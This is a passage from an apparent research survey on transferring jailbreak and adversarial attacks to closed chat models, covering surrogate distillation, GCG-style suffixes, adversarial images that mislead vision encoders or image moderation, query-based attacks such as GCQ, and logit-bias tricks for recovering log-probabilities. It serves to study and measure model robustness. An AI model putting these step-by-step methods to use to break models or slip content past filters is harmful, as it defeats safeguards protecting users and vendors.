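Two groups have tested the idea on open-weight models. Meade and colleagues trained a student on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The student refused almost as consistently as its teacher, and a search on it found suffixes that worked against it within the first few steps. They tried suffixes from 21 surrogates or sets of surrogates, including the student, on other models. Suffixes from even the best of these almost never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so having a student of the target did not help.

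Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, got the opposite result. They made three teacher-student pairs, each combining models from different families, such as Llama-3.1-8B as teacher and Qwen-2.5-7B as student. The teacher answered 52,000 instructions, all harmless, and the student trained on the answers, along with 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its refusal behavior. After this training, jailbreaks that worked well on the student succeeded more often on the teacher, as did new GCG suffixes optimized on the student.

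Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Meade and colleagues used a student from the same family as its teacher, and Angell and colleagues found that distillation within a family barely makes two models more alike. Angell and colleagues also report an improvement over an untrained surrogate, which is possible even if the final success rate stays low, while Meade and colleagues counted successes on a target that had resisted most direct attacks. Distillation probably improves a surrogate without making every target breakable.

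Harmless replies are enough, and an outsider with an ordinary account can collect them. Asking 52,000 questions about cooking and grammar also looks much less suspicious than sending a stream of requests that get refused. But these experiments used only open-weight models as teachers, so they don't include the test that Zou and colleagues asked for, with a student of Claude or GPT-4.

### Shared representations

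Angell and colleagues give a more general explanation that includes distillation as a special case. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, before it produces the first word of its response. If two models represent prompts similarly, an adversarial prompt that works on one should also work on the other.

Representations from different models may have different lengths, so one cannot compare the numbers directly. The researchers compared neighbourhoods. They took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt and each model, the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Writing G and G′ for the sets of all such neighbour pairs in the two models, the similarity is

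|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of pairs that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one.

The researchers applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 inputs to 20 open-weight models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each input ten times, and a judge scored the replies. For each pair of source and target models, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Strength was the average score of the source's ten replies, while success depended on the best of the target's ten. They calculated the probability that an input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than an input that failed.

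Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models. For dissimilar pairs, it was sometimes good and sometimes poor. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is encouraging for the theory because commercial models are large. However, the measure only shows whether the same inputs tend to work on both models, and it can be high even if very few inputs work on the target.

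Similar models also tend to have similar training data, which might cause the transfer by some other route. The distillation experiment helps because it changes the similarity deliberately. Training Qwen-2.5-14B on replies from Gemma-2-27B raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. Transfer improved at the same time. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't isolate similarity as the cause, because the curves for similarity and transfer did not match exactly and distillation changes more about a model than this one measure.

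To explain why one suffix transfers between two models and another does not, one has to look at what each suffix does, because the models' overall similarity is the same in both cases. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal representations. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. The paper sets out to test whether transfer is harder for requests whose representations already point in this direction, and easier for suffixes that push the representation far in the opposite direction or a perpendicular one.

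Another possibility is that models process the gibberish as meaningful text. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the representations of such strings lie close to those of the texts they are meant to elicit. It hypothesises that the model in effect processes the string as a meaningful instruction. Related models might then process it the same way, although the paper calls transfer an open problem. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their suffixes contained a garbled but recognisable request to start with an agreeing word, and that such fragments seemed more common when the search used several requests and several models.

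### Filters as an explanation of failure

These explanations concern only the model, but an attack has to get through the whole service. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter on the user's text was partly responsible for the low success rates on Claude, because the chat window often returned no reply from the model. In at least one case, they got past it by playing a harmless word game with Claude 2 before making the request. They found no such filter in Anthropic's API, so it can't explain failures there.

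### Choosing a surrogate

If similarity matters, the best surrogate is a model closely related to the target. Such a model is sometimes available, because a company may build its product by training a public model further on its own data. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies this case. The target was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with additional training, and the surrogates were other versions of the same model. Adding surrogates raised the success rate moderately, by less each time, and a small, varied set gave most of the benefit. Each new surrogate requires more training and computation, so an attacker has little reason to collect dozens.

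Leading commercial models don't have such an obvious public parent. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models would be natural surrogates for its closed models, but none of the experiments discussed here used them. The closest case is *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which studies AI assistants with long-term memory. The attacker plants text that the assistant stores and acts on in a later session. The researchers optimised their prompts on GPT-5-mini, then sent them unchanged to GPT-5, a larger model from the same developer. The table gives success rates for four kinds of memory. "Mem0" is a memory system, and "retrieval" means the assistant searches its stored texts for relevant passages.

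| Target | Explicit memory | Mem0 | Retrieval | Earlier conversation kept in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (optimised) | 15% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5 (transferred) | 5% | 0% | 70% | 35% |

Nearly all of the effect carried over with retrieval, but none of it did with Mem0. *Trojan Hippo Bench* attributes this failure to the precise formatting that such a memory requires. A model from the same family can therefore be an excellent surrogate for one attack and useless for another. The experiment also shows why people transfer attacks between closed models. The researchers expected higher success rates from optimising on GPT-5 itself, but the queries were too expensive.

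The surrogate's size may also matter. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), which transfers images instead of suffixes, attributes its weak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a surrogate far smaller than the targets.

An attacker can also use open-weight models to imitate a service that generates several replies to each request and has a scoring model pick one. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, evolving prompts that made the candidate replies more alike and more compliant, so that the scoring model had fewer safe replies to choose from. They report that the prompts also elicited harmful replies from GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

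### Results on later models

Suffix attacks still work very well on GPT-3.5 but poorly on most later models. The first three rows of the table come from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which ran the same attacks on several targets, and the last two from *TAO-Attack*. AmpleGCG is a model trained to generate suffixes in bulk, and DSN is a suffix attack also designed to suppress refusals.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | Later models |
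|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.33% | GPT-4o 12.67%, Claude Sonnet 4 1.33% |
| AmpleGCG | 92.33% | GPT-4o 13.00%, Claude Sonnet 4 3.33% |
| DSN | 88.00% | GPT-4o 11.00%, Claude Sonnet 4 1.67% |
| GCG | 30% | GPT-4 Turbo 0%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 4%, Gemini 2 Flash 0% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | GPT-4 Turbo 8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6%, Gemini 2 Flash 4% |

GCG appears twice, with success rates of 98.33% and 30% on nominally the same target, GPT-3.5. The two papers built and judged the attack differently, and may have used different versions of the model. Readers can therefore infer little about how well an attack transfers from its name unless they also know the surrogates, the number of suffixes and the judge.

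TAO-Attack builds its suffix on Vicuna-7B alone. Besides its ranking of swaps, it also changes the loss, which first penalises refusals that follow the agreeing opening. Once the opening appears, the loss penalises the model's current harmless continuation, which pushes the search towards suffixes that obtain real content. This raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 30% to 82% but made little difference on the other three models. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test set of 50 requests, so 4% would be two requests. The set included the 25 requests used in the search, so even the low rates may overstate the attack's success.

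This pattern is consistent with the distillation hypothesis, since Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5 outputs. It is equally consistent with developers having improved their safety training and filters, and these figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Lian and colleagues report the best result on a more recent model. Their Semantic Representation Attack accepts any reply with the wanted meaning, rather than requiring a fixed opening, and uses readable text instead of gibberish. The search extends the request a few tokens at a time, considering only continuations to which a language model assigns high probability, and checks the meaning of the reply. A stronger version, SRA+, always runs the search on Vicuna-7B. Lian and colleagues argue that different models interpret ordinary text similarly, so attacks written in it should transfer better, and they derive a mathematical bound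 to support this. Transfer between open-weight models is consistent with their claim. With 15 seconds of computation, prompts built on Vicuna-7B succeeded on Vicuna-13B 84.42% of the time, compared with 28.46% for AutoDAN, an older readable-text method.

On GPT-4.1, SRA+ succeeded 46.67% of the time, only slightly more often than TAP (43.33%), a method in which another language model rewrites the request. The plain requests alone succeeded 16.33% of the time. On GPT-5, SRA+ succeeded 18.67% of the time, while the plain requests and all the compared methods that work on closed models scored 0%.

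The 18.67% success rate calls for some caution because it is the best result from four settings that Lian and colleagues tried on GPT-5. The settings differ in how many tokens the search adds at a time: one token gave 1.67%, two gave 16.67%, four gave 18.67% and eight gave 16.00%. Three of the four did about equally well, so the success is probably not due to chance. But the attacker had to query the target to find out which settings work, and to that extent the attack was not a pure transfer.

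The researchers reached GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter. They believe that GPT-5 often began to comply before the filter stopped the reply. But according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter, so the model may never have started replying. The zeros for the other methods are also ambiguous, because GPT-5 may have refused or the filter may have blocked the prompts.

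OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and these rates do not carry over to its successors.

### Exact outputs

Hayase and colleagues found that transferred suffixes cannot force a model to produce one particular sentence. This is probably because an exact sentence requires every token to be right, while a suffix that steers the model only roughly can still make it comply in some wording. Zou and colleagues tried to force exact sentences only on models whose weights they had, and those sentences averaged 16 tokens. If a suffix makes each of 16 tokens nearly certain on the surrogate but only 70% likely on the target, the chance of getting the whole sentence from the target is 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. To do better, the attacker has to correct the suffix using the target's own output.

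### Interpreting a failed transfer

A transfer attack needs a surrogate on which the search succeeds, enough similarity between the surrogate and the target, and a way past any filter. If any of these is missing, the attack fails, and a tester can't tell from the refusals which one it was. A tester who sends suffixes from Vicuna to a new commercial model and gets only refusals has learned only that those suffixes don't currently work on that service. The vendor may even have blocked them specifically, since Zou and colleagues showed their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Meade and colleagues declined to draw firm conclusions from closed models partly because of this possibility.

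A model can resist attacks transferred from other models and still be vulnerable to attacks developed on it directly. In tests by Meade and colleagues, suffixes from other models had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But RAILS and the shared GCG suffix of 2023, which both used Llama-2-7B-Chat itself in the search, broke it on more than four-fifths of requests.

The same can happen with a closed target when only the attack changes. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Claude Sonnet 4 withstood nearly all the GCG suffixes. The "Adaptive" attack, from the same group of transferable attacks, succeeded on 11.93% of single attempts and on 44% of requests when it could use its full allowance of queries. On GPT-4o, GCG did better, with 12.67% against 4.53% for single attempts by the Adaptive attack. A tester using only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was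 harder to break.

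## Transferred image attacks on chat models

Most commercial chat models also accept images, so attackers can optimise images as well as text on open-weight models, then use them against the commercial models. Attackers have been very successful at making current models misdescribe images this way, but much less successful at using images to make a model answer a request it is meant to refuse.

### Why pictures are easier to optimise

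A digital colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in these experiments, has 150,528 values. Changing a value by one step is such a small change that the gradient usually predicts its effect well, whereas it predicts the effect of token swaps poorly. An image attack can therefore follow the gradient directly, without GCG's trial and error.

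An attacker can design an image against a vision encoder alone, without a complete chat model. The encoder turns an image into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the image and its parts, and a connecting network passes these to the language model. Many open-weight models use CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI published in 2021 and trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Vendors of closed models rarely disclose their encoders, but if a vendor's encoder represents images much as CLIP does, an image that misleads CLIP may also mislead the vendor's model.

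The altered picture still has to look like the original to a person, so each colour value can change by at most ε. Most recent papers use ε = 16/255, which is 16 of the 255 steps in either direction, or about 6% of the range.

### A perturbation built on several encoders

Suppose the attacker wants a model to describe a sailing boat when it is shown a lemon cake. The cake is the source picture x and the boat is the goal picture g. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

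Σₘ wₘ [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(g))], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where fₘ is the m-th encoder, wₘ is its weight and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, add a second term that compares parts of the two pictures. Their attack, IAU-FOA, works as follows:

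1. Make five copies of the current picture at different brightness levels and tint each at random.
2. Run the copies through five surrogates: three versions of CLIP, another encoder called DINOv2, and the small open-weight model InternVL3-1B. Compare the embeddings of the whole picture with those of the goal picture. Also sort the embeddings of small patches into ten clusters and match them with similar clusters from the goal picture.
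3. Average the gradients over the copies and change the pixel values in steps of 1/255 to lower the loss, without going beyond ε.
4. Repeat this 300 times and send the result to the target.

The attack therefore takes 300 × 5 × 5 = 7,500 gradient calculations on open-weight models and no queries to the target. The brightness and tint changes keep the perturbation from depending on exact colours, which a vendor's software may alter. In a test on six commercial models, the average success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without these changes, to 69.2% without the patches, and to 80.0% when all encoders had equal weight.

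Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, improved the loss in another way. They compared how CLIP and open-weight chat models arrange the same 1,000 pictures internally, much as Angell and colleagues did with prompts. The models were sometimes more alike in an earlier layer than in the final one, which previous attacks had used. Nie and colleagues' O-Attack therefore aligns the cake with the boat in several late layers of CLIP at once. When they amplified the perturbations, they could see outlines of the goal picture. Perhaps the attack succeeds partly by drawing a very faint boat over the cake, which any good encoder would detect.

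### Misdescription and forbidden requests

A high success rate at making a chat model misdescribe images is weak evidence that images can jailbreak the same model. To make the model call a cake a boat, the attacker only has to mislead the encoder, because the language model then describes what the encoder passes on. To get an answer that the developer wanted to withhold, the attacker has to change how the language model responds to a request it already reads correctly. The loss for that attack usually depends on the encoder, the connecting network and the language model, any of which may differ in the target.

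### Misdescription from Bard to Claude Opus 4

By 2023 researchers had used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, to steer open-weight chat models such as LLaVA towards chosen descriptions. Dong, Chen and colleagues then tried transferred pictures on commercial products in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023). Their code repository, *Attack Bard*, lists a success rate of 22% on Bard for pictures that changed the encoders' embeddings, and 10% for pictures that changed the text description produced by surrogate models. Bard rejected another 5% of the first group. It misdescribed none of the unaltered pictures. The success rate was 26% on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Bard also had filters for faces and toxic pictures, and the researchers got past the toxicity filter 36% of the time.

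In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models with 57 pictures from the standard ImageNet collection, all of which the models recognised before the attack. They built the perturbations on three CLIP models and asked each target whether the picture contained the object it showed. A "no" counted as a success, so the attacker did not have to make the model see any particular thing. They also tried improving the pictures by having the target compare two versions at a time, using up to 1,000 queries.

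| Target | Transfer only | Queries only | Transfer, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.9% | 50.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% | 35.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35.1% | 45.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 49.1% | 14.0% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.6% | 26.3% | 64.9% |

With 57 pictures, each rate is uncertain by up to ±13 percentage points, and Haiku 3.5 and Opus 4 differ by only two pictures in the first column. The gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models is too large to be due to chance, as is the rise in successes on Opus 4 from 18 to 37 when the attacker used queries. Testing with transfer alone would have missed about half of the pictures on which this attacker could fool Opus 4.

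Zhang and colleagues infer from the transfer column that OpenAI's models use an encoder very similar to CLIP, a plausible guess that nobody outside the company can check. The experiment's perturbation limit was 32/255, twice the usual one, so the rates are not comparable with those of most other papers.

### Results on the models of 2026

Most later experiments gave the attacker a harder task, which was to make the model describe a chosen goal picture. Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 source pictures with 1,000 goal pictures and asked each target model for a description of at most 25 words. GPT-4o scored the similarity between the target's descriptions of the altered picture and the goal picture from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. This standard is loose, but pictures rarely meet it by accident, since two older attacks, COA and AnyAttack, succeeded less than 1% of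 the time on average against six commercial models.

The table shows their results on newer commercial models, from August 2026. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack are the two strongest earlier attacks in their comparison.

| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
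| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer model versions are not consistently harder to mislead. The GPT-5.6 models resisted IAU-FOA somewhat better than their predecessors, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, on which the attack succeeded for 67.2% and 69.6% of pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports the opposite trend for Anthropic's models, with success rates rising from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

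Improvements in the attacks have mattered more. Nie and colleagues tested M-Attack, published in 2025, and their own O-Attack on GPT-5.4, using the same three CLIP surrogates and the same ε. M-Attack succeeded 29.1% of the time and O-Attack 77.2%. Averaged over ten commercial and open-weight models, the rates were 36.2% and 77.1%. Low transfer rates in 2025 were therefore partly due to weaker attacks.

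The choice of ε can even decide which model looks more robust, as two of the attacks in the same paper show:

| Limit ε | MPCAttack: GPT-5.4 | MPCAttack: Claude 4.6 | O-Attack: GPT-5.4 | O-Attack: Claude 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25% | 10% | 52% | 40% |
| 12/255 | 35% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| 16/255 | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.2% | 81.6% |

For all five attacks that Nie and colleagues compared, GPT-5.4 was the easier target at 8/255 and Claude 4.6 was the easier target at 16/255. The first two rows contain only whole percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 pictures, so small differences in those rows mean little. But the reversal occurs with every attack. It also makes it hard to extend the guess about OpenAI's encoder to later models, since a close relative of CLIP ought to be the easier target at every ε.

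Success rates agree better between papers for image attacks than for suffixes. On GPT-5.4, MPCAttack succeeded 43.5% of the time in tests by Nie and colleagues and 39.0% in tests by Jia and colleagues. The two papers used the same limit and judged success in much the same way.

Letting the model reason for longer before it answers is not a reliable defence. Against GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of pictures without reasoning and on 70% at high reasoning effort. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that FOA-Attack, an older and weaker method, still had success rates of 27.7% on GPT-5.4 and 51.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. These results would be expected if the error arises in the encoder, because the model would then be reasoning from a misread picture.

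Cleaning up the picture first helps more, but not enough to stop most attacks. Jia and colleagues applied six such defences before sending pictures to six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered the average success rate of IAU-FOA from 85.5% to 80.3%. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%, and the best defence, a trained network called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%. The attack was not adapted to any of these defences, so an attacker who knew which one a vendor used could probably do better.

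When a vendor or website uses a chat model to screen pictures, an attacker who causes the model to misdescribe them can get forbidden material past this safeguard without making the model break any rule. Nie and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained a given kind of unsafe content, such as violence. Their perturbations lowered the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%.

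### Pictures that unlock forbidden requests

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for a single picture that would make a model comply with any forbidden request sent along with it. For surrogates m and pairs of requests qⱼ and wanted answers aⱼ, they minimised

L(x) = − Σₘ Σⱼ log pₘ(aⱼ | qⱼ, x).

This loss is nearly the same as the one for a universal suffix, with an image x in place of the suffix. As with other jailbreaks, there is no limit ε on the perturbation.

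The search for adversarial images always succeeded on the models it used, typically within 500 gradient steps, and breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one. But across more than 40 open-weight models, the images had almost no effect on any model outside the search, even when it had the same vision encoder or language model as a model used in the search.

The images transferred only to near-copies of the surrogate, models that had started from the same weights and trained on some additional data. One image raised a score for harmful, useful answers on these models from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the surrogate itself. Optimising an image on eight near-copies together brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum. Even this method failed on a model that began with the same components but whose makers had first trained the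 connecting network separately. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical to transfer. An outsider attacking a commercial product has no near-copies of it and doesn't know how its parts are connected.

They also suggest that the search has too many possible pictures to choose from. The number of possible 20-token suffixes has roughly a hundred digits, while the number of possible 512 × 512 pixel pictures has nearly two million digits. The search can therefore easily find a picture that exploits peculiarities of all eight surrogates, and nothing steers it towards one that exploits something more general. This would explain why eight models were as easy to break as one.

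Freedom can't be the whole explanation, since misdescription attacks also adjust every pixel and transfer well, although they work under a tight limit and aim at a meaning that other encoders share. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests another difference. In experiments on image classifiers, perturbations of the image transferred to other classifiers, while perturbations of a classifier's internal representations hardly did. A jailbreak image reaches the language model only as internal representations. If the result also holds for language models, the image would mislead one model in a way that is meaningless to another.

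Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility of transferable image jailbreaks and thought that constraining the image might help. In 2026, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* introduced UltraBreak, an attack based on this idea. During the search, UltraBreak randomly rotates, scales and moves the pattern. It also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours robust shapes such as letters over fine noise. These constraints make the loss harder to minimise, so UltraBreak rewards answers close in meaning to the target answer instead of requiring exact tokens.

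The paper reports that images built this way on a single surrogate transfer better, on average, than those made by earlier gradient-based methods. This weakens the general conclusion of 2024. It is not yet strong evidence about leading commercial models, because the three commercial models in the main tests, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were among the smallest their vendors offered.

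An attacker can also avoid the transfer problem by writing part of the request into the image as ordinary text. FigStep, one such method, needs no surrogate model or gradients because it relies on the target model's ability to read text in images. It needs a new image for each request, which is mainly a drawback for attackers with many requests.

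## Attacks that use extra features of the interface

Many programming interfaces return more than the text of a reply. An attacker can use some of this extra information to test each change to an input on the target model, whereas a transfer attack gets no feedback from the target while the attacker is building it. Token probabilities are the most useful extra information, because the attacker can compute all or part of the loss from them.

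### Greedy Coordinate Query

Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), the attack that Hayase and colleagues used on GPT-3.5, keeps the filter and the check of GCG but gives them to different models. A small open-weight model on the attacker's own computer shortlists the swaps, and the target's log-probabilities decide among them. Only the second part costs API fees. The attack also keeps a buffer, a list of the best suffixes it has found and not yet tried to improve. On GPT-3.5 the buffer held 128 suffixes of 20 tokens each, and every round went as follows:

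1. Take the suffix with the lowest loss from the buffer and make 8,192 copies of it, each with one token changed at random.
2. Compute the loss of all the copies on the local model and keep the 32 with the lowest.
3. Obtain the true loss of those 32 from the target.
4. Add each one that beats the worst suffix in the buffer, and drop the worst.

The buffer's main purpose is to save money. The loss is a sum over the tokens of the target text, and each token can only add to it. Once a candidate's partial sum exceeds the loss of the worst suffix in the buffer, the attacker knows the candidate will fail and stops paying for the remaining tokens. This cut the cost of the attack by about 30%.

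The attacker must also account for how the target tokenizes text. If the search puts the tokens "lem" and "on" side by side, the target will probably tokenize the text as the single token "lemon", making a score for the pair useless. GCQ therefore converts each candidate to text and retokenizes it before scoring it.

The local model was Mistral 7B in a version without safety training. It would be a poor surrogate for a transfer attack, because it has no refusals for the search to overcome. GCQ can still use it because the local model only selects promising changes to check, and the target's responses correct its mistakes in every round. Sitawarin and colleagues proposed a similar attack in *PAL* at about the same time, but did not test it on exact sentences.

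### Exact sentences

Hayase and colleagues wanted the target to output a particular harmful sentence word for word. Forcing an exact output matters most when a program acts on what the model writes. For example, if an assistant orders a cake whenever its model prints a certain line of code, a reply that merely agrees to order one has no effect.

The methods were first compared on open-weight models. The "helper" is the model the attacker used in place of the target, either for the whole search or only for the shortlist.

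| Method | Helper | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, pure transfer | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | 0% |
| GCG, pure transfer | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | 0% |
| GCG, pure transfer | Vicuna-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0% |
| GCG, pure transfer | Vicuna-7B | Gemma 2 2B | 0% |
| GCQ | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | 38.8% |
| GCQ | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 79.1% |
| AutoDAN | None | Vicuna-7B | 0.2% |

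Pure transfer failed, even between two sizes of the same model. Checking candidates on the target raised the success rate from 0% to 38.8% with the same helper and target. AutoDAN, which works well for ordinary jailbreaks, produced one of the 574 sentences, though at its default settings it used only about a quarter as many queries as GCQ.

A badly matched helper halves the success rate and may be worse than no helper. In the experiment described earlier, random swaps beat the original GCG on Vicuna-7B, although the random version also distributed its checks better. Unlike random choice, a filter based on another model can exclude the swaps that would have worked on the target. Size seems to matter within the Vicuna family. Vicuna-13B was a good helper against the 33B version, while Vicuna-7B was a poor one against both larger models.

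### The test on GPT-3.5 Turbo

The commercial target was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Hayase and colleagues tried to obtain 574 harmful sentences and spent at most $1 on each. GCQ succeeded on 79.6% of them for 10 cents or less and on 86.0% for 20 cents or less. The whole run cost $80, an average of 14 cents per sentence. The run also used far fewer queries than the tests on open-weight models, where each search could compute nearly 400 times as many losses.

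Most failures involved long sentences. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of sentences of up to 20 tokens, which was the length of the suffix. The researchers repeated the attack on 39 longer sentences for which it had failed, this time with 40-token prompts and a limit of $2, and obtained all of them at an average cost of 41 cents.

Much of GCQ's success came from its starting text, which repeated the wanted sentence as many times as would fit. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the model produced 161 of the 574 sentences (28%) before the search had changed anything. When the search started from random tokens instead, it succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 sentences. An attacker must also know the sentence in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that GCQ can extract information the attacker lacks. It is better evidence of a risk to assistants that act on their own output, because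 in that case the attacker knows exactly what text the model needs to produce.

GPT-3.5 was not fully repeatable, even at settings meant to remove randomness. On a second attempt, 519 of the prompts (about 90%) produced their sentence again. The measured loss of one fixed prompt varied with a standard deviation of 0.068, while the losses of the best and worst suffixes in the buffer usually differed by at least 3, so this noise hardly disturbs the search. A vendor would have to add much more noise to use it as a defense.

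The target has probably been shut down. A user's list in *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives its shutdown date as 28 September 2026.

### Log-probabilities and ordinary jailbreaks

An attacker who wants a jailbreak rather than an exact sentence needs less information about the loss. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used random search for this. According to *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the attacker puts the request into a handwritten prompt, randomly changes tokens in a suffix, and keeps the changes that make the reply more likely to start with a word of agreement. The probability of that word is often available because OpenAI's interface could list up to 20 candidates for each token of a reply.

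If "Sure" is not among the 20, the attacker sees no number for it and can't tell whether a change has helped. The handwritten prompt may matter so much partly because it can lift "Sure" onto the list, which lets the attacker see whether later changes help.

The first word is only part of a jailbreak, however. *TASO* divides the chance of success into two cases:

P(success) = P(A) · P(success | A) + P(B) · P(success | B),

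where A stands for an agreeing opening and B for a refusing one. The second term is usually small. Log-probabilities of the opening tell the attacker about P(A) but nothing about P(success | A), the chance that an agreeing reply goes on to deliver. Suppose a suffix raises P(A) from 1% to 90%, but only a third of the replies that begin with "Sure" contain a usable cake recipe. The attack then succeeds about 30% of the time, and further work on the suffix can add very little. *TASO* therefore alternates between improving the suffix and having a second language model revise the surrounding prompt in response to the target's failed replies.

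### Scores from a moderation service

Attackers can also get a loss from a content filter. OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that rates a text for several kinds of harmful content, with a score between 0 and 1 for each. Hayase and colleagues attacked the version current in early 2024, text-moderation-007, using the sum of the scores as the loss. They didn't need a helper model or the service's unpublished thresholds for flagging a text, and the service was free.

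The attack searched for one 20-token suffix that would stop any harmful sentence from being flagged. After 2,000 requests of 32 texts each, it found a suffix that worked on 99.2% of the 554 sentences not used in the search. A 5-token suffix worked on 94.8% but took 40,000 requests to find. The service missed about a third of the sentences even without a suffix, so the attack could only make a difference on the other two-thirds.

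Moderation scores, like log-probabilities, let an attacker see small progress that a verdict alone would hide. OpenAI has nevertheless made them more widely available. According to its *Changelog*, developers have been able to request moderation scores for both the input and the output along with a model's reply since June 2026. These scores come from a newer moderation model, so the 2024 success rates may not apply to it. The scores would help an attacker most if they resembled those of the filters that actually block requests, but outsiders don't know whether they do.

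### How OpenAI narrowed the channel

Until about September 2023, an attacker could send OpenAI's interface a suffix followed by the sentence they wanted the model to produce, and receive the log-probability of every token in both, so one request was enough to compute the loss. OpenAI then stopped returning log-probabilities for text customers supplied.

Hayase and colleagues got round this by combining two other features. The interface still listed the five most likely tokens at each position of the reply, and it allowed customers to add a bias b to the score of any token, which makes the model choose that token more often. A large enough bias lifts any token onto the list. The probability shown there is wrong because of the bias, but the attacker knows b and can undo its effect:

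p = p′ / [eᵇ(1 − p′) + p′],

where p′ is the probability shown and p the true one. If a token has a true probability of one in a million, a bias of 13.8 raises it to about one half, a value the attacker can read accurately. The right bias is easy to guess during a search, because each new suffix differs from an already measured one by a single token. The first guess worked more than 99% of the time.

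The price went up because the customer could set only one bias per request, and each token of the sentence needs its own. For a prompt of n tokens and a sentence of t tokens, one loss now cost

nt prompt tokens and t(t + 1)/2 reply tokens.

With n = 20 and t = 16, this takes 16 requests totaling 456 tokens, whereas a single 36-token request was enough before. The attack on GPT-3.5 came after this change, so its costs of 10 and 20 cents already include the higher price.

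In March 2024, OpenAI changed the interface again, and the bias stopped affecting the list of likely tokens. It still affected which token the model chose. An attacker could therefore raise the bias on a token until the model chose it over its usual favourite. The bias at which this happens, b*, gives the missing number:

log p = log p(favourite) − b*.

An attacker can find b* by binary search, with each request halving the range in which it can lie. If b* is between 0 and 16, 11 requests are enough to find it to the nearest hundredth. If each token needs 11 requests instead of one, an attack that cost 14 cents would cost about $1.50. This is a rough illustration, but it agrees with Hayase and colleagues, who in May 2024 considered the route still open but significantly more expensive.

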